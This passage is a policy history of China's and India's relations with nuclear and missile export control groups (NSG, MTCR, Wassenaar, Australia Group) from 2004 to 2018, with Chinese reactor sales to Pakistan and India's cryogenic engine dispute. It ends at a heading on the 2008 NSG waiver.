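Wolf answered that China had cooperated in the Zangger Committee for seven years, and that its nuclear exports had improved more than its missile and chemical ones. He said that delaying its NSG application over missiles would only endanger nuclear cooperation. He also rejected a comparison with Russia, which had caused difficulties in the NSG to protect its nuclear sales to India. Such supply relationships were "not an issue for China", he said. This was his weakest argument, since China had just signed a reactor contract with Pakistan, which, like India, was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

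Wolf said the United States would have preferred that China not sell the second reactor. But the reactor would be under IAEA inspection, and the NSG had always let new members complete "agreements and contracts" they had made before joining. China had also said it would inform the group about the project, although the guidelines did not require this.

Gary Ackerman, a New York Democrat, asked whether Wolf had seen the contract. Wolf had not, and he did not know of anyone who had asked to. The State Department had asked for "full information" and, as far as Wolf knew, had not yet received a reply. Ackerman compared China to someone who claims to have a warrant to enter a house, and said he would tell such a person to "show me the warrant". Wolf doubted that the United States could demand such a commercial document, and noted that the American reactor maker Westinghouse might not show its contracts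 to a third party either.

Ackerman thought the administration was wasting its leverage, but Wolf thought it had less leverage than Ackerman supposed. When asked, Wolf said he believed the NSG would probably admit China even if the United States stayed neutral. Some of his colleagues were less comfortable with admission than his testimony suggested. Zaborsky cites a Reuters report that Under Secretary of State John Bolton and Defense Department officials privately opposed it.

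The NSG met in Gothenburg the following week and admitted China, Estonia, Lithuania and Malta, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Questions U.S. Support for China Joining Nuclear Group*. Membership took effect on 10 June.

### The refusal in Seoul

China was seeking entry to the MTCR at the same time, with a worse record. In 1991 the United States imposed sanctions over M-11 missiles for Pakistan. It lifted them the next year, after China promised to follow the MTCR's guidelines, and reimposed them in 1993 after reports that China had shipped 34 complete missiles. China replied that the M-11 could carry 500 kilograms only 280 kilometres, 20 kilometres short of the MTCR's threshold. American experts answered that the missile could reach 300 kilometres with a slightly lighter payload. In 1994 China agreed that missiles would be judged by their inherent capability, not by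 the range their makers advertised.

In November 2000 the Clinton administration concluded that Chinese organisations had transferred complete M-11s, but waived the sanctions in return for another pledge. It also offered to discuss a new quota for launching American satellites on Chinese rockets. Ten months later the Bush administration penalised a Chinese company for selling missile parts to Pakistan, and the offer lapsed. China published a missile control list modelled on the MTCR's in August 2002, shortly before a summit with Bush.

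After the MTCR's Polish chairman invited China to take part, China's foreign minister wrote in September 2003 that Beijing was ready to consider membership. Talks began in Paris in February 2004. Kerr and Boese reported in *China Seeks to Join Nuclear, Missile Control Groups* that American officials were already doubtful, and that one spoke of continuing problems with enforcement. The Arms Control Association dates China's application to July 2004, but Zaborsky, writing that October, had found only a vice minister's statement that China was willing to join. China had made its wish to join clear before the MTCR's members met in Seoul from 6 to 8 October.

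The missile regime's members could not agree to admit China. *Missile Regime Puts Off China*, an article in the Arms Control Association's magazine, quotes an American official as saying, "They're not there yet." In the weeks before the decision, the United States had imposed sanctions on eight Chinese companies. It accused one, Xinshidai, of spreading missile technology and the other seven of unspecified dealings with Iran. China said the sanctions were wrong and that its export controls were rigorous. The members also turned down ten other countries, including Romania, Kazakhstan and Slovenia.

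The United States pressed the objection hardest. American and British officials said in interviews for the Arms Control Association's *China's Export Controls* that Britain and Russia gave China more credit for progress than Washington did, but that every member thought China still had to stop more exports. The members did not take up China's membership at their 2005 meeting in Madrid.

By then the main difficulty had shifted from China's laws to how it applied them. Its missile control list was almost identical to the MTCR's, but its licensing officials took a narrow view of which goods could have a military use, especially when the buyer was in Iran. The government published no figures on licences, refusals or prosecutions. It announced its first convictions, of two chemical companies, only in 2004, and did not say what the companies had done or how it had punished them. At Dandong, on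 the border with North Korea, customs officers lacked basic equipment for scanning vehicles and large containers.

Zaborsky thought the members should admit China anyway. China was the kind of supplier the MTCR existed to restrain, unlike other candidates such as Malta and Cyprus, which exported no missiles. He proposed bringing Chinese firms into space projects with American partners so that China would have something to lose. He believed sanctions had had little effect because most of the sanctioned companies did no business in the United States. With Brazil in mind, he also cautioned China that membership might bring it less technology than it hoped.

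China remains outside the MTCR, though it says it applies the regime's guidelines. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* describes its application as still under review. According to US government reports, Beijing has stopped transferring complete missile systems, but Chinese firms still sell parts and materials. The State Department found that in 2018 they supplied items on the MTCR's list to missile programmes in Iran, North Korea, Syria and Pakistan. In 2022 American officials raised a number of cases with Beijing, and most remained unresolved a year later. In April 2026 the department named firms and people in China as the main source of a range of goods for Iran's ballistic missiles.

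How much the Chinese government knows or wants to know about the trade is harder to establish. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, told Politico in 2017 that China had put too little effort into stopping it, and that after 20 years this "becomes a choice". Lyle Goldstein, a China specialist quoted in Defense Priorities' *China's missile, nuclear secrets still spreading despite promises of non-proliferation, report says* (2026), thinks the government is nervous about such dealings and that they may well continue without its approval. Both may be right, since the government could dislike the trade and still put little effort into policing it.

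### More reactors for Pakistan

China kept selling reactors to Pakistan after it joined the NSG. After the second Chashma reactor, it built two more of similar size there, then two near Karachi, which World Nuclear News' *Karachi 2* describes as the first exports of the larger Hualong One design. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a fifth reactor is under construction at Chashma at an estimated cost of $4.8 billion, most of which Chinese credit will cover.

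| Reactors | Agreement or contract | Construction and operation |
|---|---|---|
| Chashma-1 | 1990 | In operation since about 2000 |
| Chashma-2 | May 2004, or 2000 according to the World Nuclear Association | In operation since 2011 |
| Chashma-3 and -4 | Agreement in 2008, construction contract in 2010 | Construction from 2011; on the grid in 2016 and 2017 |
| Karachi-2 and -3 | Chinese promise reported in 2013 | Construction from 2015 and 2016; Karachi-2 started up in 2021 |
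| Chashma-5 | 2017 | First concrete in December 2024; due to operate by 2030 |

The five reactors that China has started since it joined come to about 4,000 megawatts, against 325 for Chashma-1.

China argues that these sales are grandfathered. In September 2010 its foreign ministry said the third and fourth reactors were "based on" a 2003 cooperation agreement with Pakistan, made the year before China joined. Wolf's explanation of the rule to Congress partly supports this argument, because he spoke of earlier agreements as well as contracts. But if a general agreement can cover any reactor the two countries later decide to build, the exemption would never end.

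China also seems to have told the NSG something different in 2004. *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* (Hibbs 2011) reports that people present when China joined recalled that it had listed the exports it still owed Pakistan and had declared no intention of selling power reactors beyond Chashma-2. Indian and American officials told The Hindu that the 2004 declaration did not include the third and fourth reactors. These recollections are the best evidence available because the NSG keeps its proceedings confidential, and if they are accurate, China did what Lantos had feared.

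The other members did little about it. At the NSG's 2010 meeting, several members, including the United States, asked China to explain. Chinese officials said only that all their exports would follow the guidelines. American officials maintained that China needed the group to grant it an exemption, and Van Diepen told Congress that the United States would vote against one. According to NTI, China never asked for one. Hibbs found no common response among the other 45 members and feared they were drifting towards a policy of "don't-ask-don't-tell".

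The United States had weakened its own position in 2008 by persuading the NSG to exempt India from the same rule, and Pakistan demanded equal treatment. Hibbs thinks the exemption changed the calculation in both Beijing and Islamabad. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Pakistani officials were already saying in April 2005 that China wanted to build more reactors, three months before Washington and New Delhi announced their deal. But the exemption probably made the sales easier to defend.

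The reactors are far less dangerous than what China supplied in the 1980s. The IAEA inspects all of them, and its board unanimously approved the inspection agreement for Chashma-5 in March 2026, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. That agreement does not settle whether the NSG's guidelines permit the sale. Inspections also do not remove a risk Wolf had raised, that the project would bring Chinese and Pakistani scientists into contact and China would have to make sure they exchanged nothing they should not.

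The NSG's rules grandfathered the project but did not oblige other members to help with it. In 2010, PPG's Shanghai paint company pleaded guilty in an American court to shipping high-performance coatings from the United States through China to Chashma-2 without permission. A Chinese construction company pleaded guilty to similar exports two years later.

Smaller, more secretive nuclear sales have also continued. In 2007 a company in Dalian supplied Iran with maraging steel and other sensitive materials for its nuclear programme, and in 2009 a Shanghai company ordered 108 pressure gauges of a type usable in centrifuges. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to a China-based company for contributing to Pakistan's uninspected nuclear activities. American reports, however, attribute such sales to firms and individuals, and indicate that the Chinese government is no longer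 directly involved.

### China's account of its role

The Chinese government says it has always kept its promises. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs declared in an April 2004 fact sheet, *China* (2004), that China had never helped another country develop nuclear weapons. Khan's account and much American intelligence contradict this. The fact sheet also lists China's three conditions for nuclear exports: the buyer must use them for peaceful purposes, accept IAEA safeguards and not pass them on without China's consent. Pakistan's reactors can meet all three conditions, none of which requires full-scope safeguards.

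Soon after the admission, Lucas explained in *China Enters the Nuclear Suppliers Group* that China saw itself as a representative of the developing world and wanted to protect poorer countries' access to nuclear energy. China's position has changed little. In *China and Multilateral Export Control Mechanisms* (2024), the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs presents China as a member that helps revise the NSG's guidelines and lists while protecting peaceful trade. The ministry wants the NPT to be the standard for the group's work and takes credit for "serious discussions" about who may join, a reference to the dispute over India, whose membership China opposes.

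China keeps more distance from the groups it has not joined. The ministry says China stays in contact with the MTCR, the Australia Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement, and urges them to stay technical and not to interfere with legitimate trade. China would prefer universal rules negotiated by all countries. This is a milder form of its old complaint that these three groups and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which it has since joined, were cartels.

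### Restraint or a veto at little cost

One reason to view China's membership favourably is that its exports had changed. In the 1980s it supplied weapons-grade uranium and a bomb design, but by 2004 it sold reactors subject to inspection and had an export law. Wolf added that membership would regularly expose Chinese officials to the views of 40 other governments. Lucas welcomed the chance for all five recognised nuclear powers to coordinate their controls.

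But most of this improvement came before China joined. The Congressional Research Service dates the sharp reduction in China's nuclear and missile transfers to the 1990s, when the United States was offering reactor technology and threatening sanctions. China also made its pledges on uninspected facilities and Iran and adopted its control lists in those years. The prospect of NSG membership may have encouraged the later steps, but it cannot explain the earlier ones, since China declined to join in 1997.

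Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project made the opposite case in 2004. If China could go on supplying Pakistan, he asked, "What are the Chinese really giving up?" As a member of the Zangger Committee, China had already promised to export only under inspection, and its control lists already matched the NSG's. The main new obligation it took on in 2004 was to require full-scope safeguards, and it has not applied them to Pakistan, its most important customer outside the NPT. In exchange, it got a veto, which it has used against India. The NSG also cannot adopt a common position on the Pakistani reactors without China's consent.

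The evidence on Pakistan favours Milhollin. Elsewhere, membership may have led China to turn away buyers in cases that never became public. Chinese firms have kept supplying missile programmes while the MTCR has kept China out, which fits Zaborsky's argument for admitting it. But these missile exports do not prove that China would have behaved worse outside the NSG. Its nuclear record was already better than its missile record when the two groups made their decisions, which is why the NSG admitted it and the MTCR refused it.

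## India joins three supplier groups, 2016 to 2018

In June 2016, India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which had turned China away. It joined the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018. Unlike Brazil, India gave up no missiles, and it kept its nuclear weapons. The United States had sanctioned India's space agency in 1992 for buying a Russian rocket engine, but from 2010 it sponsored India's entry into all four supplier groups. That change in American policy would probably have brought India most of what it has gained since, even without the memberships.

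### The Russian rocket engine

India built its space programme with foreign help. A Soviet rocket launched India's first satellite in 1975, and Indian engineers worked closely with American, Soviet and French colleagues through the 1970s, according to *India and Non-Proliferation Export Control Regimes* (Sood, 2018). The help shrank after India announced a guided-missile programme in 1983. A defence ministry agency ran that programme and the civilian Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) built the satellite launchers, but the MTCR's controls covered both kinds of rocket. After India tested its Agni intermediate-range missile in 1989, the United States cancelled a $1.2 million sale of equipment that simulates the stresses of re-entry, according to Down To Earth's *Rocket row will delay space plan*.

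ISRO was then planning a larger launcher, the GSLV, to carry communications satellites towards an orbit about 36,000 kilometres up. It needed a cryogenic upper stage, which burns liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen. These propellants give more push per kilogram than other common rocket fuels, but they have to stay extremely cold, and few countries could build an engine for them. In January 1991 ISRO ordered two flight-ready stages from the Soviet space organisation Glavkosmos, with an option on three more. The contract was worth 2.35 billion rupees and included the technology to make the stages in India, according to The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026).

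S. Chandrashekhar, who worked in ISRO's launch vehicle office, believed that the deal violated the MTCR's guidelines, that the United States would therefore inevitably impose sanctions, and that the Soviet Union was too weak to withstand the pressure. He later told the journalist Gopal Raj that nobody at ISRO had been willing to listen.

The United States imposed sanctions on ISRO and Glavkosmos on 11 May 1992. For two years it would license no exports to them, admit no imports from them and give them no government contracts, according to the US State Department's *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992). All the MTCR's members had concluded that the sale was inconsistent with the guidelines, but only American law prescribed a penalty, and a US official did not know whether any other member would impose one.

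India said the engines would put communications satellites into orbit. Richard Boucher, the State Department's deputy spokesman, replied that this made no difference, because the technology was "virtually identical, no matter what the purpose of it is". He said governments therefore had to draw the line by the type of technology (Scherr 1992, *Missile Technology Sale Draws US Sanctions*). Indian critics answered that a cryogenic engine makes a very poor weapon. The Wire pointed out that crews need days to fuel it and mount it on a rocket, while armed forces want missiles they can fire at short notice.

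Both sides had a point, since the sale clearly came under the MTCR's strictest controls, but no country has fielded a missile with a hydrogen engine. The MTCR's list controls rocket engines by total impulse, which is thrust multiplied by burning time, and its strictest category begins at 1.1 million newton-seconds. The Russian stage held 12,500 kg of propellant, and a hydrogen engine expels its exhaust at about 4,500 metres per second. Multiplying the two gives a total impulse of roughly 56 million newton-seconds. The Week gives a similar figure, 50 times the limit, although it also claims that the contract fell outside the regime.

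Washington put more pressure on Moscow than on New Delhi. If Russia dropped the technology transfer, it could enter the commercial launch market and take part in the space station. According to India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993), Yuri Koptev, who led the Russian side in the talks, told parliament that good relations with the United States would earn Russia about $600 million, compared with $350 million from India. Other accounts put the Indian contract at only $120 million, which would have made the choice even easier. On 16 July 1993 the Russian foreign ministry told India's ambassador that Glavkosmos could no longer transfer the technology or the production equipment. It invoked force majeure, the clause that excuses a party when unforeseen events prevent it from performing.

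Russia still sold India finished engines. An Indian minister told parliament that Russia would supply four at first and three later, without the technology, according to The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India*. The Wisconsin Project's *Russia Transfer of Missiles, Missile Technology and Submarines* describes a renegotiated contract for up to nine. Some Indian space scientists claimed that Russian colleagues had already given them the drawings.

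The United States set three conditions for lifting the sanctions on ISRO: India had to forgo further Russian technology for the stages, promise Russia that it would use them only to launch satellites, and commit to missile export controls consistent with the MTCR's guidelines. A minister, R. L. Bhatia, listed these conditions in *US Pre-conditions on ISRO* (1994), a written answer to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament. He replied that the contract already ruled out military use and transfers to other countries. The two-year sanctions expired in May 1994.

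The GSLV satellite launcher first flew in 2001, with a Russian upper stage. India's own cryogenic engine failed on its first flight in April 2010 and succeeded in January 2014, more than 20 years after Russia withdrew the technology. Meanwhile, India had developed long-range solid-fuel missiles, and in April 2012 it tested the Agni-V, which has a range of at least 5,000 kilometres. Other refusals may have slowed the missile programme, but the dispute over the cryogenic engine mainly delayed the satellite launcher, as the American embargo had in Brazil, although India eventually got its launcher to work.

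### "Technology denial"

Indian officials commonly called the supplier groups "technology denial regimes". Sood, a former Indian diplomat, explains that in the 1970s and 1980s officials believed the groups kept advanced civilian technology from developing countries under the guise of stopping the spread of weapons, while the nuclear powers' own arsenals grew. Some saw this as neo-colonialism. The American refusal to sell India a Cray supercomputer in the 1980s added to this resentment. During the dispute over the engine, S. K. Singh, a former foreign secretary, complained that Americans had decided "they will have missiles and nobody else will", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Indo-Russian Space Deal Draws US Ire*. Bhatia was more diplomatic in his 1994 answer, saying that India had reservations about "discriminatory export controls as envisioned in the MTCR" but would restrain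 its own exports.

India objected that small groups of states wrote the rules among themselves. It wanted all countries to negotiate treaties that bound everyone equally. It also complained that the controls did not seem to work where it most wanted them to, since China went on helping Pakistan with nuclear weapons and missiles. This weak enforcement gave India reason to want better controls as well as to distrust the existing ones.

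In the 1980s, India's government realised that dual-use chemicals from Indian manufacturers were reaching Iran and Iraq, where the use of chemical weapons was well documented. Sood cites this as one reason India began to rethink its policy. The sales also make his description of India's non-proliferation record as "impeccable" a little generous, even if they broke no promise India had made.

### From critic to applicant

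India began with a list of dual-use chemicals, which it published in March 1993, two months after signing the Chemical Weapons Convention. Exporters could sell these chemicals only under licence or not at all. In April 1995 India added one list of special materials and equipment and another of nuclear goods. On 1 April 2000 it introduced a single list for Special Chemicals, Organisms, Materials, Equipment and Technologies, known as SCOMET. Officials had chosen its categories partly to make them easier to match to the supplier groups' lists.

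Sood gives two reasons for the change besides the end of the Cold War. India was opening up its economy and wanted fewer barriers to trade in high technology, and it feared that terrorists might acquire weapons of mass destruction. In May 1998 India conducted nuclear tests and declared itself a nuclear power, and the United States responded to the tests with sanctions. India wanted others to regard it as a responsible nuclear power, and strict export controls became a way to show that it was.

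In 2005 India turned this policy into a comprehensive law. Parliament passed the Weapons of Mass Destruction Act on 13 May and the president signed it on 6 June, according to a letter from India's mission in Vienna that the IAEA (2005) circulated. The Act covered goods and technology sent electronically, regulated brokers and goods passing through Indian ports, and included a catch-all clause for unlisted items. The statement of aims in *Weapons Of Mass Destruction And Their Delivery Systems (Prohibition Of Unlawful Activities)* (Parliament of India, 2005) began by affirming India's commitment to safeguard its security "as a Nuclear Weapon State", so India was promising to keep such weapons from others without suggesting that it would give up its own.

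Six weeks after the president signed the Act, Prime Minister Manmohan Singh visited Washington. In a joint statement of 18 July 2005, India agreed to align its export controls with the NSG and MTCR guidelines, and the United States promised to work towards full civil nuclear cooperation. When Congress approved that cooperation in 2006, it required the president to confirm that India had aligned its controls. India therefore aligned its list with the two groups well before it applied to join either, as part of a nuclear bargain with Washington that led to the NSG's 2008 waiver for India.

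President Barack Obama announced support for India's full membership in all four groups during a visit to New Delhi in November 2010. The White House's *US-India Partnership Fact Sheets* (2010) listed this support as one part of a four-part reform of export controls between the two countries. Under the conditions reported by The Hindu, India would join "in a phased manner" and adopt the groups' controls as it did so. The United States thought India should qualify for the Australia Group and Wassenaar once it controlled every item on their lists. It also intended to consult the other members about their membership criteria, according to IDSA's *India's Accommodation in Multi-lateral Export Control Regimes*.

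Foreign Secretary Ranjan Mathai said in April 2012 that India should join all four groups, beginning with the NSG. Gulf News' *India's fails to get MTCR membership, but wins wide support* calls this India's first formal move. India did not apply to any of them until three years later, when it applied to the MTCR. Rajagopalan and Biswas's *Locating India within the Global Non-Proliferation Architecture* explains that Indian officials wanted to know their prospects in the NSG and MTCR, the two groups where they expected political resistance, before applying to the others.

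The resistance came mainly from Europe. Rajagopalan and Biswas interviewed officials in Austria, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland and found lingering resentment at the pressure Washington had applied for the nuclear waiver. Several governments also objected to rewarding a state outside the NPT. The treaty had little to do with missiles or conventional arms, but 30 countries belonged to all four groups, and many of their officials treated the four applications as a single issue. State Department officials told the two researchers that membership would be harder to obtain than the waiver.

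### Italy and the missile regime

India applied to the MTCR in June 2015, with American and French support. The members considered the application in Rotterdam from 5 to 9 October but did not approve it. Italy withheld its consent, and no other member supported Italy's position, according to Defense News' *Italy Blocks Indian Application to MTCR* (2015).

By most accounts, the reason was a shooting in February 2012. Two Italian marines, Massimiliano Latorre and Salvatore Girone, were guarding a cargo ship off the coast of Kerala when a fishing boat approached. Indian authorities arrested them for killing two fishermen on board. The marines said they had fired warning shots. An Italian foreign minister had already resigned over the case, and the two countries were also quarrelling over alleged bribes in a sale of Italian helicopters.

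Italy never mentioned the marines at the meeting. A person familiar with the discussion told Defense News that the case was "the subtext, everyone knew". According to the Lowy Institute's *What India has learnt about export control politics*, a British official who was there later recalled that the Italian delegate raised no objection and only asked for more time. Under the consensus rule, a request for more time has the same effect as a veto, at least until the next decision, and the member does not have to give a reason.

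The dispute with Italy eased in the spring of 2016. On 26 May India's Supreme Court allowed Girone to go home after the government supported his request on humanitarian grounds, and he reached Rome on 29 May. The MTCR's Dutch chair had circulated a proposal to admit India that would pass unless someone objected by a deadline in early June, and Italy did not object. Diplomats told The Hindu that with Girone's return Italy was "no longer blocking the consensus", and Deccan Herald also credited the improved relations. SLDinfo's *India Signs Hague Code of Conduct* (2016) quotes an Indian journalist who considered the MTCR the underlying reason for the release. The timing is consistent with a bargain, but neither government acknowledged one.

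India also subscribed on 2 June to the Hague Code of Conduct, the ballistic missile code that Brazil had stayed out of in 2002. The code asks states to announce launches in advance and show restraint in developing missiles. Each of the MTCR's 34 members then sent a note accepting India, and the chair announced on 27 June that India had become the 35th member (MTCR, 2016).

Nine other applicants also failed to gain admission in Rotterdam, and none has joined since. They were the EU members still outside the regime, including Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, to which Russia objected, according to *India's Bid to Join Missile Regime Fails* (Davenport, 2015). They had no missile programmes that worried anyone, and EU law already required them to apply the MTCR's list. India had the advantage of being a supplier whose restraint mattered. Both Washington and Moscow supported it, and the one government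 blocking it wanted something that India could provide.

A leaked American cable about Latvia's application had already mentioned talk of a similar exchange, in which EU members would support Kazakhstan in the Australia Group and Russia would let the remaining EU countries into the MTCR. The Lowy Institute concluded that India should also seek deals with the governments that had yet to decide.

### The weapons India kept

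A 1993 American policy required Brazil and Argentina to renounce their larger missiles to enter the MTCR. India already had missiles that could carry nuclear warheads well beyond the regime's 300-kilometre threshold, but it did not have to give up any of them. The regime controls exports and, as Sood notes, does not limit what members build for themselves. By 2016 Washington also had a different aim. In a statement reposted in Pacific Sentinel's *India Joins the Missile Technology Control Regime* (2016), the State Department welcomed India as a country with "substantial missile-relevant technology" whose entry would strengthen the regime.

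The Hague Code required little more of India. It calls for "maximum possible restraint" in developing missiles that can deliver weapons of mass destruction, but lets each state decide what is possible. India had already been notifying Pakistan of its ballistic missile tests under a 2005 agreement.

India did give up its chemical weapons, declaring a stockpile in 1997 and destroying all of it by 2009, the third country to do so. This helped it meet the Australia Group's requirement that members be in good standing under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But India destroyed the weapons to comply with the treaty, years before it sought to join the group.

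### Wassenaar and the Australia Group

In mid-2016 India had not yet applied to the other two groups, partly because its control list, SCOMET, was incomplete. Rajagopalan and Biswas found that SCOMET matched the NSG's and MTCR's lists but omitted some chemicals on the Australia Group's list. Indian manufacturers had lobbied against controls on these chemicals, which had many industrial uses. SCOMET also lacked "intrusion software", the tools for breaking into computers that Wassenaar had added to its list in 2013. India had to define the term without also restricting the programs security firms use to test their clients' defences.

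In 2017 the Indian government revised its export-control list to include the items that Wassenaar required. It replaced a 17-category list of military stores with a munitions list of 22 categories, according to the Indian Defence Review. Wassenaar's munitions list also has 22. Firstpost's *Wassenaar Arrangement plenary begins* (2017) reported that the United States, Russia, France and Germany all supported India's application ahead of the members' meeting in Vienna that December.

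Wassenaar's membership criteria mention the NPT, which India rejects. Rajagopalan and Biswas had argued that this need not matter, because the text asks for adherence to the treaty only "where applicable". At their meeting on 6 and 7 December 2017, the members agreed to admit India, which joined the next day. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *India becomes 42nd WA Participating State, 8 Dec. 2017* (2017) quotes their statement, which began by confirming that the existing criteria continued to apply. The members may have meant this as a signal that India's entry should not become a precedent.

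ThePrint's *India joins Wassenaar Arrangement, now has greater access to sensitive technologies* says Italy had blocked India's entry to Wassenaar too, for two years, until Prime Minister Paolo Gentiloni visited New Delhi in October 2017. Two years is hard to reconcile with Deccan Herald's report that India had not applied by June 2016, though Italy could have objected before India formally applied. Bauer, Brockmann and colleagues, in *The export control regimes*, also suggest that the end of the dispute with Italy may have eased India's entry into both remaining groups. They add that China belonged to neither. China was blocking India in the NSG but had no vote in the three groups that admitted India.

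No member of the Australia Group is known to have objected to India joining. The group sent a mission to India in 2017, and at its meeting that June members expressed "very strong support" but did not make a decision, according to the Australia Group (2018). They later reached a consensus between meetings to admit India. India then reaffirmed that it wanted to join, and became a member on 19 January 2018.

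### What India gained

V. K. Singh, an Indian minister of state, told parliament in July 2016 that MTCR membership should ease access to high technology for the space programme and help Indian firms find foreign partners, including in defence, according to the Lok Sabha's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (2016). The MTCR guidelines treat members and non-members alike, so two press claims do not fit them. DW's *India joins missile export control regime* (2016) said that India would now be able to buy high-end missile technology, and SLDinfo had claimed that no member could sell armed drones to a non-member.

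The United States eased licensing for India because of the two countries' partnership, before India joined any of the groups. In January 2011, two months after Obama's visit, the US Commerce Department removed nine Indian space and defence organisations from its list of restricted buyers. It also moved India into the country group that its regulations use for MTCR members, more than five years before India became one. Washington thus treated India as an MTCR member for licensing purposes while Italy and others had yet to agree to admit it.

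The memberships helped India get easier access to American exports. *Export Compliance Obligations for Transactions between U.S. Companies and India*, a law firm's note, predicted in December 2017 that joining Wassenaar and the Australia Group would reduce the number of exports to India that needed a licence. In August 2018 the Commerce Department gave India the top tier of its Strategic Trade Authorization, a rule that lets American firms export many controlled goods without a separate licence for each sale. The department cited India's membership of three supplier groups and its status as a "Major Defense Partner", which Washington had created for India in 2016. Most countries in the top tier belonged to all four groups, but the United States included India although it was not in the NSG. The authorization does not cover missile technology.

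Drones are weaker evidence of the value of membership. In October 2024 India signed a contract for 31 American MQ-9B drones, which can carry weapons. But in 2020 the United States had decided to treat slower drones such as the MQ-9B as less sensitive under the MTCR, after it failed to persuade the other members to change the rules. It then approved MQ-9B sales to Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates, neither of which belongs to the regime. India would probably have got the drones without joining, if it stayed on good terms with Washington.

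The MTCR seems to have made more difference to the BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India makes with Russia. Russia was already a member of the regime, and the missile's declared range had been 290 kilometres, just below the threshold. In March 2017, less than nine months after India joined, the two countries tested a version that could fly about 450 kilometres. Under the guidelines, Russia could have approved the longer range case by case even before India joined, because the missile's warhead weighs 200 to 300 kilograms, well under the 500 kilograms that would put it in the strictest category. India's membership probably made the approval easier for Russia to defend.

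Joining the MTCR did less for BrahMos exports. In 2016 some Indians were calling on the government to sell the missile to Vietnam, which it had so far declined to do. The first foreign buyer was the Philippines, which signed a contract worth about $375 million in January 2022 and received its first missiles in April 2024. These were the 290-kilometre version, which India could have sold without belonging to the MTCR.

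As a member, India also comes under the exemption in the American sanctions law, so a sale like Russia's in 1991 would no longer trigger the same penalties. But membership came too late to help India with cryogenic engines, the technology it had most wanted, because by June 2016 ISRO had been flying its own for more than two years.

Indian sceptics had expected much of this. After the 1974 test cut India off from foreign projects, some in its nuclear establishment came to treat self-reliance as an article of faith and rejected any suggestion that India needed foreign technology. ISRO's engine supported their case, though it also showed how much time self-reliance had taken. Even supporters of membership promised little. Sood sees the MTCR's value in reassuring foreign licensing officials about India's controls. Rajagopalan and Biswas concede that India was already restricting its exports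 in line with the groups' rules "without any benefits", and that each supplier would still decide for itself what to sell.

Many Indian officials hoped that joining would help India enter the NSG. An official familiar with the MTCR bid said that strengthening the NSG application was one of India's "primary motivations" for joining, according to the Arms Control Association's *India Joins Ballistic Missile Initiatives* (2016). After India joined the third group, the foreign ministry again hoped that the NSG would take India's credentials into account, The Wire's *India Enters Australia Group, Inches Closer to Joining Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2018) reported. China has still kept India out, so the three memberships have not yet achieved this aim, although they have made it harder to argue that India's export controls are the obstacle.

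### India as a member

The same official told the Arms Control Association that India's effect on the spread of missiles would depend on how vigorously it applied the controls. Much more is public about India's lists than about how it enforces them. Several ministries review licence applications together, and the defence ministry's production department licenses most munitions. In 2022 parliament amended the Weapons of Mass Destruction Act to prohibit the financing of banned activities and to let the government freeze the assets of those involved. Nayan and Kolås (2016), in *India's Membership of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, pointed to the harder task licensing officials face in reaching every company that makes dual-use parts. State-owned companies make India's missiles, but many private firms, some of them tiny, make these parts.

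The main dispute over India's exports since it joined has concerned Russia. In October 2024 the United States sanctioned more than a dozen Indian companies that it accused of supplying Russia's war effort in Ukraine with goods such as electronics and aircraft parts. India's foreign ministry replied that, as it understood the matter, the transactions had not broken Indian law.

This may well be true, and it would not put India in breach of Wassenaar's rules. Russia is itself a member, and the members have never been able to agree on an embargo against it. Western governments have instead imposed their controls on Russia nationally and through the EU, and India has not joined them. In joining the groups, India accepted their lists and procedures but not the American view of who should be denied the goods.

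India's criticism of the groups has softened considerably. Its government objected to "discriminatory" controls in 1994, but said in 2018 that joining the Australia Group would contribute to international security. Nayan and Kolås observed that India, once a critic of the MTCR, was now its partner. The change is incomplete, as India's abstentions on China's UN resolutions showed. Membership did not cause most of it. India had started to build its controls in 1993 and had accepted the MTCR's guidelines before it applied, so it had already changed its mind about much of what the groups did by the time they admitted it.

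There is no public sign that India has obstructed the three groups. An Indian ambassador chaired Wassenaar's annual meeting in November 2023, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023), and the members updated their control lists that year. India can now retaliate against China, however. Kumar (2016), writing for an Indian army think tank weeks after India joined the MTCR, noted that India could veto Chinese membership there. India has had little need to, since China's application has not advanced.

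## India and the Nuclear Suppliers Group: a waiver without membership

India joined three supplier groups between 2016 and 2018 but remains outside the NSG, which other governments founded in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. In 2008 the NSG's members exempted India from the rule that had cut it off from most nuclear trade, so it can buy reactors and uranium from them. India applied for membership in 2016, but China, a member since 2004, has led the opposition, and India still has no vote on the group's export rules.

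### The test that started the group

*The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Reitmann, 2025) says that India made the plutonium for its 1974 device in a reactor supplied by Canada, using heavy water from the United States. *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (National Security Archive, 2014) includes records of Secretary of State Henry Kissinger admitting to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too.

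Kissinger wanted a small, discreet meeting of the leading exporters. France was the hardest to persuade. It had refused to sign the NPT, so it did not belong to the older Zangger Committee. American officials feared that France would undercut the committee's members by selling without requiring inspections. French officials feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves and being isolated within it. To win France over, Kissinger promised its foreign minister that the new group would decide by consensus, and France joined. China now uses the consensus rule to keep out India, which is a nuclear-armed state that has not signed the NPT, as France was then.

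The other founders accepted weaker rules in return for French participation. France opposed full-scope safeguards, which are inspections of all a buyer's nuclear activities, and the members did not require them until 1992. Stewart (2025) argues in *Finally a functional regime* that the NSG was incomplete until the 1990s. Before then, the group's common rules allowed members to sell India a reactor if the IAEA could inspect it.

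### The 2008 waiver

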